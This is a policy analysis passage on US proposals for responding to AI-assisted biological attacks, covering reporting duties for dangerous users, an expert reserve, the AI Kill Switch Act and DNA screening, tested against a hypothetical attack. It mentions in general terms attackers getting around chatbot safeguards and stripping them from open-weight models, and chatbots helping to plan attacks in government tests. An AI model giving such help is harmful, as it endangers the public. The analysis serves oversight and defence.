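Because Moran's bill includes the word "potential," a developer might have to report a user who had obtained instructions for a poison even if he had not hurt anyone. The California and New York laws would not require a report of an attack until it had caused mass casualties or enormous property damage. A user whom the chatbot refused may be just as dangerous as one who got instructions, but a company could argue that its safeguards worked and that there was no incident. A bill meant to catch dangerous users would have to cover refused requests explicitly.

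A seven-day reporting deadline is reasonable for a plot that takes months, but far too long if an attacker is about to strike again. The reports would go to the Commerce Department and, in the worst cases, to Congress, but the FBI is the agency that most needs to know about someone planning a poisoning.

Moran separated the reporting rule from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, hoping that a narrower bill would pass sooner. That larger draft, by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Trahan and Obernolte have since introduced another part of their draft as a separate bill. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit might find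 a weak filter before an attacker does, but it would not replace a report about a particular person.

### Experts the government could call up

Even if an agency had the duty to trace an attack to a model, it would need people who could do the work. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that most of these experts work outside government and that officials could not hire them in time.

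One of its scenarios is very close to the third job. An attacker gets around the safeguards of a company's leading model and uses it with biological design tools to create and release a new pathogen. AI specialists then establish whether AI was involved, trace the attack to particular models and tools, work out how the attacker got past the safeguards, and help to strengthen them. This scenario needs five of the eight kinds of expertise that the report says AI emergencies may call for.

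Even the government's faster hiring routes often take three to six months, according to LawAI, and each has restrictions. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another covers company employees but bars them from doing work that regular staff already do. A third allows more kinds of work but doesn't let the government and the expert's employer split the cost of the salary. Security clearances can take even longer, often more than six months at the highest level, and only citizens can get them. Many specialists also hold shares or options in AI companies, which creates conflicts of interest.

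LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. Experts would keep their jobs, get security clearances in advance, train together and join the government for short periods in a crisis, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. A cheaper option is to write crisis clauses into future contracts and pay some specialists a retainer. Either would cost less than keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff, which LawAI considers prohibitively expensive.

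The reserve is a good idea, but the people who best understand a company's model tend to work for that company or one of its rivals. The company's employees would have a reason to play down a fault in the model, while a rival's would have a reason to exaggerate it, and both would see confidential material. Their employers would also want them at work after a serious attack. Specialists from nonprofits and national laboratories would avoid some of these problems, though there are fewer of them.

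A reservist would also have no more legal power than the agency that called him up. In the pathogen scenario, the experts examine the model and help to change it, which assumes the company gives them access.

### Who would be in charge

CNAS recommends making CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, the lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. It also recommends that AI companies help update the incident playbooks of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and take part in regular exercises with officials. It proposes a "mechanism for post-incident review" as well. If CAISI ran that review, these recommendations together would come close to making an agency responsible for the third job.

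CAISI would still depend on the developer's consent. CNAS suggests that the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. That may be politically realistic, but the plan would be of little help if an agency needed those powers before they were granted.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose tougher rules. They want Congress to require tests for biological risk before a model's release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and incident reports, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards. To win companies over, they would offer tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits to those that accept independent audits and other safeguards. Victims' families can use a lawsuit to get records that no agency has to collect, but a company with this protection may never have to hand them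 over.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Belfer report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend better biological forensics. The Belfer report calls for a national library of the traces that different laboratories and techniques leave in an organism, and for software that could recognise an agent designed largely by AI. The Commission proposes watermarking the output of biological design tools so that investigators could identify which tool produced a genetic sequence.

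These methods would be valuable if they worked, because nobody can reliably do this now. They would help with attacks that used design tools but hardly at all with those that used chatbots, because a chatbot's explanations leave no mark in an organism's genes. A watermark also works only if the attacker's copy of the tool still adds it, and someone running the tool on his own computer may be able to switch it off.

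The most expensive idea is a National Institute for Bioresilience, a public-private body with thousands of advanced AI chips, secure stores of biological data and access to the leading models on terms agreed beforehand. New Bio Emergency Services Teams could consult it during an outbreak. The institute would mainly develop advanced AI for biology, study biological threats and speed up work on treatments and vaccines. If it already had access to a developer's model and secure laboratories to test it in, it could also look for the fault, if Congress gave it that task.

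### A power to switch models off

The AI Kill Switch Act, unlike the proposals discussed so far, would let an official order a company to change or withdraw a model that is already in use. Representatives Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

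The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a proposal under which DHS could require a company to reduce what a model can do, limit who can use it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. Companies would have to be technically able to do all of this and to cut off individual users. They would also have to report certain incidents to DHS and preserve the model's parameters and operating records for investigators. The preservation requirement would settle whether a company may change its model after an attack without keeping the old version.

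Shutting down a popular chatbot would inconvenience millions of innocent people, so DHS would probably use the milder measures more often. If the weakness involved biology, for example, DHS could tell the provider to block most biology questions until the fault was found. But the listed measures only stop or limit a model, and none would fix it. DHS would also have to decide when the model was safe enough to restore, and it has little experience with such decisions.

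The government could also abuse the power to switch off a company's main product. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military use of its models, and the ability to switch those models off would give it much more leverage. A court could check this power if the law required prompt review and defined what counts as too dangerous. Senate negotiators have discussed a role for the courts in a related bill.

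### What Congress is likely to do

These bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a broader law that would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court, and stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The risks under discussion included AI helping with biological weapons, and some lawmakers wanted scientists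 at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models before wide release, according to Okaz's *أمريكا تتحرك لمنع نماذج الـ«AI» من المساعدة في تطوير أسلحة نووية وبيولوجية*.

Reuters reported that President Trump had suggested he would not sign such a law because he considered existing powers adequate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A bill that blocked state laws could also leave a temporary gap if it cancelled California's reporting duty before the federal replacement was working.

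Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress. She announced on 18 November that one of its first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, 2026). She requested the GAO tests in which four chatbots helped plan attacks, and she wants Congress to pass legislation quickly.

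Those tests left out biological weapons, and the hearing could easily do the same. But it would be a good place to discuss them because the committee oversees DHS. A senator could ask officials from DHS, the FBI and HHS which of them would find out why a chatbot had helped an attacker, and who would check the repair. If each named one of the others, the committee would know that none of them considers this its job.

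Some of the work doesn't need Congress. The president could order agencies to revise their plans, hold exercises and list the AI experts they already employ. The Federation of American Scientists says he could also create its proposed working groups by executive order. LawAI points out that the government's personnel office could authorise a special hiring route for AI emergencies. The Super Intelligence Force, which is reviewing what existing powers allow, could recommend all of this by February.

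### The two-city attack again

In the hypothetical case, the attacker used a hosted chatbot and then an open-weight model on a laptop, and the FBI identified him on day 45. The table shows what each proposal could have added.

| Proposal | The hosted chatbot | The model on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and drills that include AI companies | An earlier search for his account, if the provider had flagged it | Nothing until investigators find the laptop |
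| A duty to report dangerous users | Possibly an arrest before the attack | Nothing, because the developer cannot see its users |
| Early-warning clearinghouse | A route for warning other developers | Advance notice of what the model could do, if its developer had to report |
| Reserve of AI experts | Testing within days instead of months | An account of what the model could have told him |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to restrict the service, and preserved evidence | Nothing, because the copy keeps working |
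| Tests before release | Perhaps stronger safeguards | Perhaps no public release |
| Screening of DNA orders | A blocked order, if he needed one | The same |

Of the measures that act through the chatbot, a duty to report users had the best chance of saving the 90 people. It would have worked only if the provider noticed the attacker. Suppose its filter flagged his account 60 days before the release and a reviewer saw the danger that day. If the provider had to report within seven days, the government would have known at least 53 days before the attack. His move to the laptop would not have protected him, because the report would have identified the account and perhaps his means of payment.

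If health officials had realised on day 12 that the outbreaks were connected and deliberate, better plans might have helped the FBI reach the attacker about a month sooner, perhaps before he wiped the laptop or the provider erased his deleted chats. With a contact list and an agreed procedure, the FBI could have asked the main providers that day to recheck accounts their safety systems had already flagged for questions about the same agent. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act would let the providers answer if they believed lives were at risk. This arrangement would cost less than anything else in the table. Limiting the request to flagged accounts would spare most users a search, but it would also miss an attacker whom no filter had caught.

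The other proposals take effect mainly after day 45, when they could protect people from the next attacker. If officials began hiring AI specialists that day by the faster routes, the specialists would arrive between about day 135 and day 225. A reserve could get a team to the provider within about a week. On day 45, DHS could also order the provider to restrict biology questions, although a provider facing that much publicity would probably do so anyway. The order would matter most if the provider denied that its model was at fault.

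Even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act and funded the reserve, nobody would be required to confirm that the repair worked. Congress would need to add a provision naming the agency that must test the corrected model and report the result.

### What is left for open-weight models

LawAI's report includes a case in which hackers steal a powerful model and spread it online, which leaves officials in much the same position as with the model on the laptop. The experts in that case assess how dangerous the model is, look for ways to limit misuse and help other companies guard their own models, but they don't get the stolen one back.

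The remaining options are measures taken before a model is released. Wasil and colleagues suggest that, for the few models that pose a credible threat to national security, the government could forbid developers to publish the parameters or require them to show that the risk is acceptably low. The Commission wants secure facilities for testing models, including open-weight ones, before release.

Such a test could make safeguards look better than they are. In the bioweapon scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company tests its model before publishing it. Some of its scientists warn that users may get around the safeguards, but the tests suggest that the safeguards are good enough, and executives approve the release. Users later do get around them. A useful test would therefore have to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because some users will eventually remove them.

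Restricting the release of open-weight models would make it harder for researchers to study how AI works, and for hospitals and small companies to use AI without sending private data to anyone else. An American rule would also not bind a foreign developer that published its model abroad, and it would come too late for models people have already downloaded.

Other proposals focus on the materials. S. 3741, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and the sequences they order, under rules from the Commerce Department. It had not reached a committee vote by the summer of 2026. The Commission cites an open letter from June that supports mandatory screening and lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as its first signatory. Screening doesn't depend on where the customer got his plan, so the rule would work equally well whether he used a chatbot,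 a model on his own laptop or a library.

Screening has its own weaknesses, including the failure of most commercial programs to recognise the redesigned proteins in 2025. It also can't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, for example, the sender already had the spores in a flask at work.
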